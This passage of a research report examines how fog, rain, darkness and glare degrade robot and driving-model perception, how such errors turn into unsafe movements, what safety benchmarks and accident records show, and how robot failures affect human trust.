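Adding the sensors to colour images gained about 7 points in fog, 6 in dust and 4 in darkness, but less than 1 in rain and nothing in snow. Ke and colleagues attribute the small gains in rain and snow to their simulator, which alters the image much less for these conditions than for fog and dust. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the sensors would help in real downpours or blizzards.

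#### Better-looking images, worse detection

Detection was better when Qwen used all sensors than when it used colour alone, even though the resulting images were less like the clear originals. On a separate set of images, its average pixel error was 50.6 (out of 255) with all sensors and 42.9 with colour alone. This is probably because pixel error is averaged over the whole picture, so a slightly wrong shade of sky raises it more than a missing forklift, which covers fewer pixels.

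How realistic a reconstruction looks doesn't show whether it is safe to use, because a convincing one may show clear tarmac where a person is standing. An ugly one may still be good enough to work with.

#### Heavier weather, but not always worse perception

Ke and colleagues also held ten viewpoints fixed and increased the intensity of rain, snow, dust and fog in ten steps. Pixel error rose almost steadily with intensity. Detection scores correlated only weakly with intensity and sometimes went up when the weather got worse.

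Part of this may be chance, since each step of each kind of weather is based on ten images. Another possible reason is that a scene's difficulty depends on how far away its objects are, because in the fog equation contrast loss increases with distance as well as density. With a visual range of 200 m, an object 5 m away keeps 91% of its contrast, and doubling the fog's density lowers that to 82%. For an object 50 m away, the same change lowers it from 38% to 14%.

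One set of results from the driving benchmark *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) shows a similar oddity. Path error was slightly lower in heavy artificial rain than in light artificial rain, but the collision rate was higher. The planned path was off by an average of 0.69 m with clean images, 0.79 m in light rain and 0.75 m in heavy rain, while the collision rates were 0.29%, 0.44% and 0.48%.

### Driving models in fog and darkness

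Engineers have more experience with weather in automated driving than in any other branch of robotics, and some of the newest driving models are VLAs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj of Nvidia tested one of these, Alpamayo R1, by altering the camera images from 1,996 real drives. The model has ten billion parameters and outputs a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a sentence explaining it.

| Condition | Average path error | Explanation changed | Path changed by more than "5 m" |
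|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Dense fog (about 100 m) | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness raised to 160% | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Very heavy grain | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The deviations in the last column combine the shifts at all 64 points of the path. The formula squares each shift, adds the squares and takes the root, so a path that shifts by the same distance $e$ everywhere scores $\sqrt{64}\,e = 8e$. Such a path reaches "5 m" when each point has moved by 63 centimetres, which could mean drifting towards the edge of the lane or just driving a little slower. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that such deviations are enough to carry a car across several lanes, but their own definition doesn't support this.

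The model's explanations are more worrying. In one example with very heavy image grain, the model stopped describing a vehicle directly ahead and wrote that nothing needed attention. It stated this as confidently as it had described the clear scene. Following another vehicle was among the situations where performance dropped most, although the model's paths there had been especially accurate in clean images.

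These tests used recorded drives, so the car never left its original route and errors could not build up. The artificial fog also did not reproduce wet roads or drops on the lens.

Yan and colleagues wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice test questions about camera, lidar and radar recordings from real drives in rain, fog, sleet and snow. Many of the vision-language models they tested chose cautious actions but misjudged where the danger was and which paths were safe.

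This kind of caution may depend little on what the model detects in the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that every model it tested scored better on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes, even though the daytime images are easier to read. At night, the right answer to questions about headlights or lower speed is usually yes, so a model can score well by guessing from the setting. Similarly, a model that always recommends slowing down in fog would appear cautious on a test even if it failed to detect a cyclist on the left.

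### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

The best-documented case from public roads also involves a system losing track of the vehicle ahead. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor.

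NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes it had reviewed, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software did not recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

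Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA notes that Tesla has also said a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare. If this means using the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve some detail, but not where glare has already saturated the sensor cells.

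In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked how far FSD can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us" and asked whether public statements are accurate, such as one that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions.

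NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the answers, including the one about the radar document, to 23 September (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). An engineering analysis is the last step before the regulator closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). By early December 2026, there were no reports of either.

NHTSA has not yet decided whether the alleged defect, a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, exists. The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate without the distances driven with FSD, which NHTSA has requested. It suspects under-reporting as well, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify every relevant crash. The case does show that a camera-based system can keep driving when conditions hide the vehicle ahead, and that the driver may learn of this too late to take over.

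### Delivery robots, walking robots, drones and arms

None of these driving and perception studies tested a delivery robot, a legged robot or a drone in real weather. Ke and colleagues used the viewpoints of drones and ground robots, but no robot moved, so their scores can't show whether a better image would have led to a better action. Results from cars apply only partly to these robots. A delivery robot has more time to stop than a car, but its cameras sit low, where wheels and feet splash dirty water. A drone doesn't rely on traction, but wind pushes it around, and its cameras may find too few landmarks over fresh snow to work out its position.

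The definition of reduced visibility in NHTSA's letter excludes ordinary rain and darkness if the car can handle them with its wipers and headlights. Those same conditions may reduce visibility for a robot that has neither.

The fog filter in LIBERO-Plus is the closest thing to a weather test in the main benchmarks for robot-arm policies, but the published noise scores don't show its effect separately. LIBERO-Plus applies the filter to a finished image of a tabletop, and the simulated fog probably doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does. The real-robot tests of lighting and blocked cameras took place indoors with dry objects. An arm unloading parcels in the rain would have to deal with drops on its wrist camera, glare from wet surfaces and slippery boxes at the same time.

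## How does poor perception turn into unsafe behaviour?

A bad image causes harm only through the movements the robot makes in response. The same misreading can be harmless in one task and break something in another.

### From a misread image to contact

Suppose a shadow makes a policy aim 2 centimetres to the left of a mug's centre. A VLA doesn't output a position for the mug, so the error first becomes visible when the arm moves towards the wrong spot. A gripper that opens to 8 centimetres has only 5 millimetres to spare on each side of a 7-centimetre-wide mug, so one finger comes down on the rim or knocks the mug over. With a 3-centimetre cube, it would have 2.5 centimetres on each side, and the grip would probably succeed despite the error.

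Errors in distance are more dangerous, because the arm converts them into force. Many arm controllers act like a spring between the gripper and its commanded position. If the spring has stiffness $k$ and a surface stops the gripper a distance $\Delta x$ short of that position, the gripper presses with

$$F = k\,\Delta x$$

At a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a command that ends 2 centimetres below the table top produces 40 newtons of force. A command that ends 10 centimetres below it produces 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. Further commands in the same direction raise the force, which fits the high forces Suh and colleagues measured with frozen images. An arm with a force limit would stop earlier.

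Perception errors can also cause drops and falls. A robot that grips an object too near its edge may drop it when the arm speeds up, or it may open its gripper beside the shelf instead of above it. A walking robot that doesn't lift its foot high enough for a kerb catches it on the edge.

If the policy fails to detect a person, contact needs no position error at all.

### Why one error leads to more

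People who demonstrate a task mostly do it well, so the recordings contain few examples of an arm recovering from being 3 centimetres off course. A policy that imitates these demonstrations therefore tends to drift further once it leaves the demonstrated paths.

A simple worst case shows how quickly the errors can add up. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a wrong movement at each step while the arm is on a familiar path, and assume that after the first wrong movement every later one is wrong too. In a rollout of $T$ steps, a first error at step $t$ spoils $T-t+1$ movements, so the expected number of wrong movements is at most

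$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a rollout of 200 steps, which takes ten seconds at LIBERO's 20 movements a second, would contain about 20 wrong movements. A policy that recovered immediately after each error would average 0.2. Doubling the length of the rollout raises these figures to about 80 and 0.4, because the first grows with the square of the length and the second in proportion to it.

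Real policies fall somewhere in between. Many small errors disappear when the next image arrives, and some developers also deliberately train on clumsy attempts. But poor perception both raises $\varepsilon$ and degrades the images the policy needs in order to recover.

### How little error in movement a policy tolerates

Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of movement errors by adding noise to π0's movement commands on LIBERO and leaving the images unchanged. At a noise level of 2.5% of the maximum, π0's success rate fell to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. Studies of reinforcement learning, where a robot practises and can learn to correct itself, often use noise of 5% or more. The VLAs tolerated disturbed images better than noisy commands, and failed only when the images were strongly disturbed.

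Guo and colleagues conclude that movement is the most fragile part of a VLA, and they attribute this to accumulating errors. Their comparison with images is a little unfair, because a 2.5% change in a pixel's value is about 6 levels out of 255, which is barely visible, while the same percentage of the movement range goes straight to the motors. The test also doesn't isolate accumulation, because noise that shakes the gripper just as it closes could ruin a grip even if every earlier error had cancelled out. A better test would inject a single error early in the rollout and measure whether the arm returned to its path.

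The result does show that the tolerance for error is narrow. Small errors repeated at every step are enough to cause a failure, even if a bad image never produces an absurd command.

### Why the arm keeps moving when the image is bad

A person who suddenly can't see usually stops, but a typical VLA is designed to produce an action chunk for every observation, and none of its possible outputs means "the view is too poor to act". π0 and its successors, for example, compute a full chunk whether the image shows a kitchen or grey fog.

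A policy could in principle learn to stand still when the camera image is bad, since a chunk of actions can consist of near-zero movements. But it would need examples, and people rarely record demonstrations in which the camera fails and the operator lets go of the controls. Training rewards the policy for reproducing the recorded movements, and the arm is nearly always moving in the recordings. The policy also still receives joint readings when the camera fails, and these, together with the instruction, may be enough for it to produce a plausible motion it learned in training. With a black scene image, π0.5's commands became smaller but did not stop.

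### Measuring harm separately from success

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures safety rather than task success. Its 66 scenarios, built in the RoboTwin simulator, add hazards to ordinary tabletop tasks. A scenario may include a hot pan, a fragile object nearby, a strip along the table edge that the arm must not enter, or a required order of steps, such as opening a container before putting something in. The tests cover five kinds of robot but include no people.

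For each hazard $k$ the simulator calculates a safety margin $q_k$ at every step. Near a hot pan, for instance, it is the distance to the heated zone minus the smallest safe distance. A negative margin is a violation. Above zero there is a buffer of width $\delta_k$, and an arm inside it adds to the rollout's safety cost:

$$CC=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,g_k\big(\max(0,\ \delta_k-q_k(s_t))\big)$$

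Here $s_t$ is the state of the scene at step $t$, $w_k$ is the weight of the hazard, and $g_k$ is a function that assigns a higher cost to deeper intrusions. Exposure time counts the steps at which at least one margin is smaller than its buffer. If the buffer is 5 centimetres wide and the arm spends 40 steps with a margin of 3 centimetres, it commits no violation but accumulates cost and 40 steps of exposure.

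In one rollout that Lyu and colleagues examined closely, the robot completed its task of lifting a pot, but it spent 62% of the time inside or beyond at least one buffer and crossed a forbidden boundary about halfway through.

Each rollout has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the task succeeded and whether any violation occurred. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with each outcome for the four models that completed the full test, with 50 rollouts per scenario. RDT is a diffusion model for two-armed robots.

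| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 0.29 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 0.39 |

The weaker models were more dangerous even though they completed fewer tasks. Safe failures were about equally common for all four models, and the additional failures of the weaker ones were unsafe. A violation occurred in 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures and 54% of ACT's. Part of this may be because failed rollouts tend to run longer, but the weaker models' successes were also more dangerous. Violations occurred in 37.5% of ACT's successes, compared with 12.5% of OpenVLA-OFT's.

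Heat was the hardest hazard for both OpenVLA-OFT and ACT. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded safely in 35% of rollouts with heated zones and 47% of those that required steps in a certain order. ACT did so in 12% and 27%, respectively. To keep clear of a hot pan, a robot must estimate distance accurately, which is harder with a poor image.

#### What happens when only the image changes

Lyu and colleagues also degraded the images in four stages: different lighting, different surface appearance, a changed viewpoint with parts of the scene hidden, and a patch designed to mislead the model. The physical scene stayed the same, so any increase in danger came from the policy's response to the image. They ran these tests on 10 of the 66 scenarios with five models, including π0 and π0.5.

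The safety cost rose early, before the rate of safe success collapsed, and both got notably worse in the last two stages. Rearranging the scene did the most harm, and ordinary rewording of the instruction did much less. The early rise in safety cost is the benchmark's most useful finding about how perception affects safety, because it means a policy with a degraded view can still finish many of its tasks while the arm passes closer to the hot pan.

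Each stage keeps the disturbances of the earlier ones, so the increase in the third stage can't be attributed to occlusion alone. The last stage is an attack, and bad weather or a dim room wouldn't produce an equivalent disturbance.

### More success, but not always more safety

Lyu and colleagues found that more capable models were also safer, and they argue that safety depends largely on competence. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested more policies and found a much weaker link between capability and safety. It left the existing tasks unchanged and checked the rollouts afterwards against eight rules. The robot breaks a rule if, for example, it presses with more than 200 newtons, moves an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilts what it carries by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to slide it into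 a wine rack.

They scored 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. On the kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successes were unsafe. The table shows results for a few of the policies as percentages of all rollouts.

| Policy | Tasks | Success | Safe rollouts | Unsafe successes |
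|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 69.4 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2 | 72.0 | 24.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6 | 82.0 | 17.0 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9 | 50.1 | 37.7 |

The two benchmarks contradict each other less than they seem to. Let $s$ be the success rate, $u_S$ the share of successes that are unsafe and $u_F$ the share of failures that are unsafe. The share of all rollouts that are unsafe is then

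$$U = s\,u_S+(1-s)\,u_F$$

A higher success rate makes a robot safer overall if failures are much more dangerous than successes. This was often the case in the tests by Fan, Xu and colleagues, where 58% of failures and 22% of successes broke a rule across 18,000 rollouts. In the kitchen tasks, however, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded nearly twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, yet about half of each model's rollouts were unsafe. For both models, 46% of successes were unsafe, but 67% of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures were unsafe, compared with 49% of GigaWorld-Policy-0.1's.

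"Unsafe" here covers both nudging a bowl by 6 millimetres and a 500-newton impact. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the simulator only approximates contact forces. In one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a rule, so some tasks may be nearly impossible to complete without breaking one. A small trial on a real SO-101 arm, which checked two kinds of rule, also found that 4 of 26 successes were unsafe.

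Some of the unsafe successes are avoidable. Fan, Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of its own successful rollouts, one safe and one unsafe, to make it favour the safe one. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A training signal based on success alone couldn't have produced this improvement, because both rollouts in each pair had succeeded.

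#### Two robots with the same robustness score

Fan, Xu and colleagues did not add visual disturbances in their main tests, so their results don't show how bad light affects safety. But the results do show why a robustness score needs a separate measure of safety alongside it. Suppose two robots' success rates both fall from 95% to 60% in dim light, and 10% of each robot's successes are unsafe. The first robot usually stops when it fails, and only 5% of its failures are unsafe. The second keeps moving, and 60% of its failures are unsafe. Overall, 8% of the first robot's rollouts in dim light are unsafe, compared with 30% of the second's, but a benchmark that counts only successes would rate them as equally robust.

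### Accident records from industry

Available records of robot accidents are mostly about factories. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents involving stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 involving mobile robots mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents to operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

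Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, counted 41 robot-related worker deaths between 1992 and 2017, according to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*. In 78% of them a robot struck the worker, often during maintenance. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes one such death, in 2018. A worker adjusted a sensor and watched the robots complete two cycles without trouble, then stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle, and its arm came down. Nothing in the account suggests that bad light or a blocked sensor was involved.

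Accidents also happen outside closed cells. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* reports that about three-quarters of the claims involved robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace.

All of these records end before Google announced RT-2 in July 2023, so they contain no accidents with VLAs. Traditional industrial robots follow fixed rules, and an arm that doesn't use a camera to choose its movements can't make a mistake by misreading an image. The records are good evidence of what a strong arm does to a person in its path, but they can't be used to estimate how often poor perception will cause a collision.

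### Delivery robots and glass

Apart from the road crashes in glare and fog, the clearest recent cases with an environmental cause come from Chicago. Within two days in March 2026, delivery robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics smashed through the glass of bus shelters. Nobody was hurt. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video and that three sensors had failed at the same time. Coco blamed both the muted light under a cloudy sky and a remote operator who chose to steer through the shelter.

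Kashani described Serve's design as layers, in which one sensor normally detects what another misses. If three sensors each independently missed an obstacle 1% of the time, all three would miss it once in a million times. But clean glass lets through both the daylight a camera needs and the pulses of a laser sensor, so sensors that use light tend to miss it together. A robotics student at the University of Pennsylvania is working on an ultrasonic sensor because sound doesn't pass through glass in the same way. Dirt also makes glass easier to detect, so a shelter can be harder to detect after rain washes it clean.

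According to Popular Science, videos of the Serve crash show the robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering into it. The hard-to-see glass would account for the robot's failure to stop, but not for the turn.

### The humanoid mishaps

Makers of humanoid robots say they know of no one their machines have seriously hurt or killed, John Keilman reports in Mint. But the newer models weigh close to 90 kilograms and can fall on someone if they lose power. The best-known mishaps have a mixture of causes, and the explanation usually comes from the maker or operator.

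The incident most often linked to lighting happened in Moscow in November 2025, when the Russian humanoid AIdol fell shortly after walking onto the stage. Vladimir Vitukhin, the founder of the company that made it, said that the hall was dark and the robot's stereo cameras were sensitive to light, according to Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025). In Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025), he also said a malfunction was possible, and according to a later report he blamed calibration. The head of a Russian technology association had previously warned that the developers had invested little in the robot's walking. Many walking robots balance using joint sensors and gyroscopes, so a dark room does not necessarily make them fall. Darkness is therefore a possible but unproven cause of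 AIdol's fall.

Other falls were unrelated to the surroundings, according to the available accounts. A prototype collapsed during a presentation at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in 2026 after a communication glitch. Qualcomm, whose chips the robot used, said that the glitch triggered a controlled shutdown and that the robot lowered itself as designed (NDTV, *AI Humanoid Robot Collapses In Taiwan During Live Demo, Video Viral*, 2026). At the World Robot Conference in Beijing the same year, a humanoid lost its remote connection, fell on its back and kept thrashing until staff pinned it down to switch it off, according to Mala Bhargava's column in Mint (2026).

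An incident at a Haidilao restaurant in California is harder to classify. In early 2026, a dancing robot there pounded a table and sent chopsticks and sauces flying. The chain denied a malfunction and said staff had moved the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request (Fox Business, *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*). An employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). The robot had too little room for its routine, which contributed to the accident, but neither account mentions bad light or a failed sensor.

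The cause of several incidents in which a humanoid kicked someone is unknown. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two that became public around September. In China, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then turned towards him and made kicking movements. Its programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could have caused those movements, and it is impossible to tell which from the video.

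## How do robot failures affect people's trust?

People who watch a robot fail usually trust it less. A few successes restore most of the lost trust, and in an emergency people may follow a robot that failed minutes earlier. These reactions can mislead people when a robot's reliability depends on the light or the weather.

### Trust and calibrated trust

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a robot when a failure would cause them some loss. Trust is calibrated when the person relies on the robot about as much as its reliability justifies. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) calls the result of too little trust "disuse" and the result of too much "misuse". *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of disuse. The combat robot SWORD went to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers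 never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

How much reliance is justified depends on the stakes as well as the success rate. If a success is worth $b$, a failure costs $c$, and doing the job by hand is worth $m$, then handing it to a robot with success rate $p$ pays off when

$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c>m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{m+c}{b+c}$$

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants made 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital. For each delivery, they could let the robot drive itself or steer it by hand. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 when they steered. Letting the robot drive itself would therefore earn more on average only if it succeeded more than 87% of the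 time (130/150). It succeeded 75% of the time, which earned an average of 12.5 points per delivery.

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low. With high trust, participants sent the robot on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. With low trust, they still sent it about half the time. Judged by points alone, even participants with low trust relied on the robot too much, but the points didn't account for the effort of steering by hand. If a failure lost participants 1,000 points, the threshold for relying on the robot would be 98%. A penalty that large is probably closer to the risk for someone working next to a strong robot arm.

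### How much performance matters

Hancock and colleagues combined studies published between 1996 and 2010. Across five of them, with 607 participants, people's trust in a robot correlated at 0.34 with its performance, such as its reliability or failure rate, and at only 0.03 with attributes such as its personality or human likeness. Performance therefore accounted for about 12% of the variation in trust.

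In experiments that deliberately varied performance, trust differed by 0.71 standard deviations, so the average person who dealt with the better robot trusted it more than about 76% of those who dealt with the worse one. The 0.71 figure comes from only two experiments. Attributes also had a sizeable effect in the experimental studies (0.47). The "environmental" factors in the analysis are things like teamwork and the type of task, not light or weather.

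### Which failures cost the most trust

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence in a coin bet counts as negative, so scores run from −5 to +5.

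Each participant first watched one of eleven videos, which showed a failure, a failure followed by a success, or a success alone. The table shows how much the average score changed after that video. About 30 people watched each video, and the standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
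| Froze for 15 seconds, then withdrew | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | – | +1.31 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters is fairly weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for several tests). People lost far more confidence in the robot when it froze than when it threw away somebody's stapler, and 42% of those who watched the thermos go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. If this pattern is real, a developer who tuned a robot only to keep people's confidence might prefer one that carries on with the wrong object to one that stops. That could conflict with safety, because a robot that freezes does no damage and stopping is often the right response to a bad camera image. But the bets measured whether people expected success,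 not whether they felt safe, and the robot didn't explain why it froze.

Poor perception can also produce the costliest failure in the table, a missed grip, which an onlooker would probably take for clumsiness.

Trust recovered quickly once the robot succeeded. When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the change in score did not differ significantly from the change after an immediate success. After two more successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Participants whose first video had shown only a failure still scored slightly lower, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else.

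Findings conflict on when a failure harms trust most. Violette and colleagues point to a recency bias, in which people give most weight to what the robot did last. But Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples' Trust*, found that severe errors at the start of an interaction did more harm than those at the end. The way researchers measure trust may add to the confusion. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, warn that a single questionnaire after a run hides how trust changed during it and is itself subject to such order effects.

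### Apologies, explanations and promises

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that tested whether a robot regains more trust by talking than by making no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was so small that Esterwood calls it practically meaningless, according to Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025).

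*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. Their trust rose after the robot succeeded and dropped sharply after it failed. After failing, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants then regained 44% of the lost trust when the robot's task was to fetch bricks, and 38% when it was to count them. Apparently everyone received the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without it. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered more than ratings of its competence, which is reasonable, since an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time.

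Mangalindan and colleagues compared four kinds of message after a failed delivery. Their model gives the probability that a person's trust stays high, or rises from low to high, after each message.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
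| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Success, no message | 100% | 21% |

One of the long explanations was that a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused the failure and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. This kind of message did the most to restore low trust, but a single success did twice as much. Each success gave a person with low trust an estimated 21% chance of regaining high trust, so regaining it would take about five successes on average. These estimates come from only 16 people, so the differences between the messages could easily be due to chance.

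In the same model, low trust never recovers while people steer the robot by hand. This makes sense, because they don't see the robot succeed on its own.

Denial kept trust high most often, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it when the robot was at fault. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), participants felt more discomfort after a denial than after an apology or compensation.

The reason for a failure also affects trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard and then explained why. The explanation repaired every aspect of trust when the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, but only its perceived ability when it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. People may therefore forgive a robot that missed an obstacle in fog more readily than an operator who knowingly sent it out in fog,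 though the experiment didn't test operators.

Repeated mistakes limit how well a robot can repair trust. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or made a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023).

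### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known evidence of too much trust is an evacuation experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it performed badly on the way. It could go into the wrong room and drive around in a circle twice (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one they had come in by.

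All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it perform badly. Only 13 people were in that group, so the true rate could be as low as about 75%, which is still high. Participants had some reason to follow the robot, because there was smoke in the hallway they had entered through. People's choices in smaller follow-up tests are harder to justify. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still did not leave by the safe route they knew.

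The researchers suggest that time pressure and the robot's apparent authority made people defer to it. In earlier simulated tests without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The volunteers were mostly students and may also have assumed that a university wouldn't let them be harmed.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images in a simulated drone mission and asked whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot, which had described itself as fallible, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Those who reversed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Participants never learned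 which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot's advice was random.

People also see less in fog and darkness, which makes them uncertain. They may then rely on a robot most when its cameras perform worst.

### Failures that come and go with the weather

A robot that can't cope with fog works normally until the fog returns, whereas one with a broken gripper fails every day until someone repairs it. The invented robot described earlier succeeds 90% of the time in normal light and only 20% in fog, but 87.8% on average because fog is rare. A user with long experience of it may learn to expect that average, which is almost right in normal light but about 68 percentage points too high in fog. Similarly, a user who has only seen the robot by day could expect too much of it at night.

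People can also trust the robot too little. Someone who first uses the robot in fog may stop using it and never find out how well it works in sunshine.

Both are inferences, because none of the experiments above varied the light or weather between a robot's successes and failures. But the experiments suggest how such misjudgements could arise. After two successes, one of Violette and colleagues' participants wrote that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". Someone who saw a robot fail on a foggy morning and succeed on a clear afternoon could naturally conclude the same, when only the weather had changed.

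How well people can see in a room may not help them much in predicting whether a robot will fail there. A robot whose cameras compensate for low light can work well in a room that seems dark to them, and an extra lamp that helps them see can make the robot fail more often.

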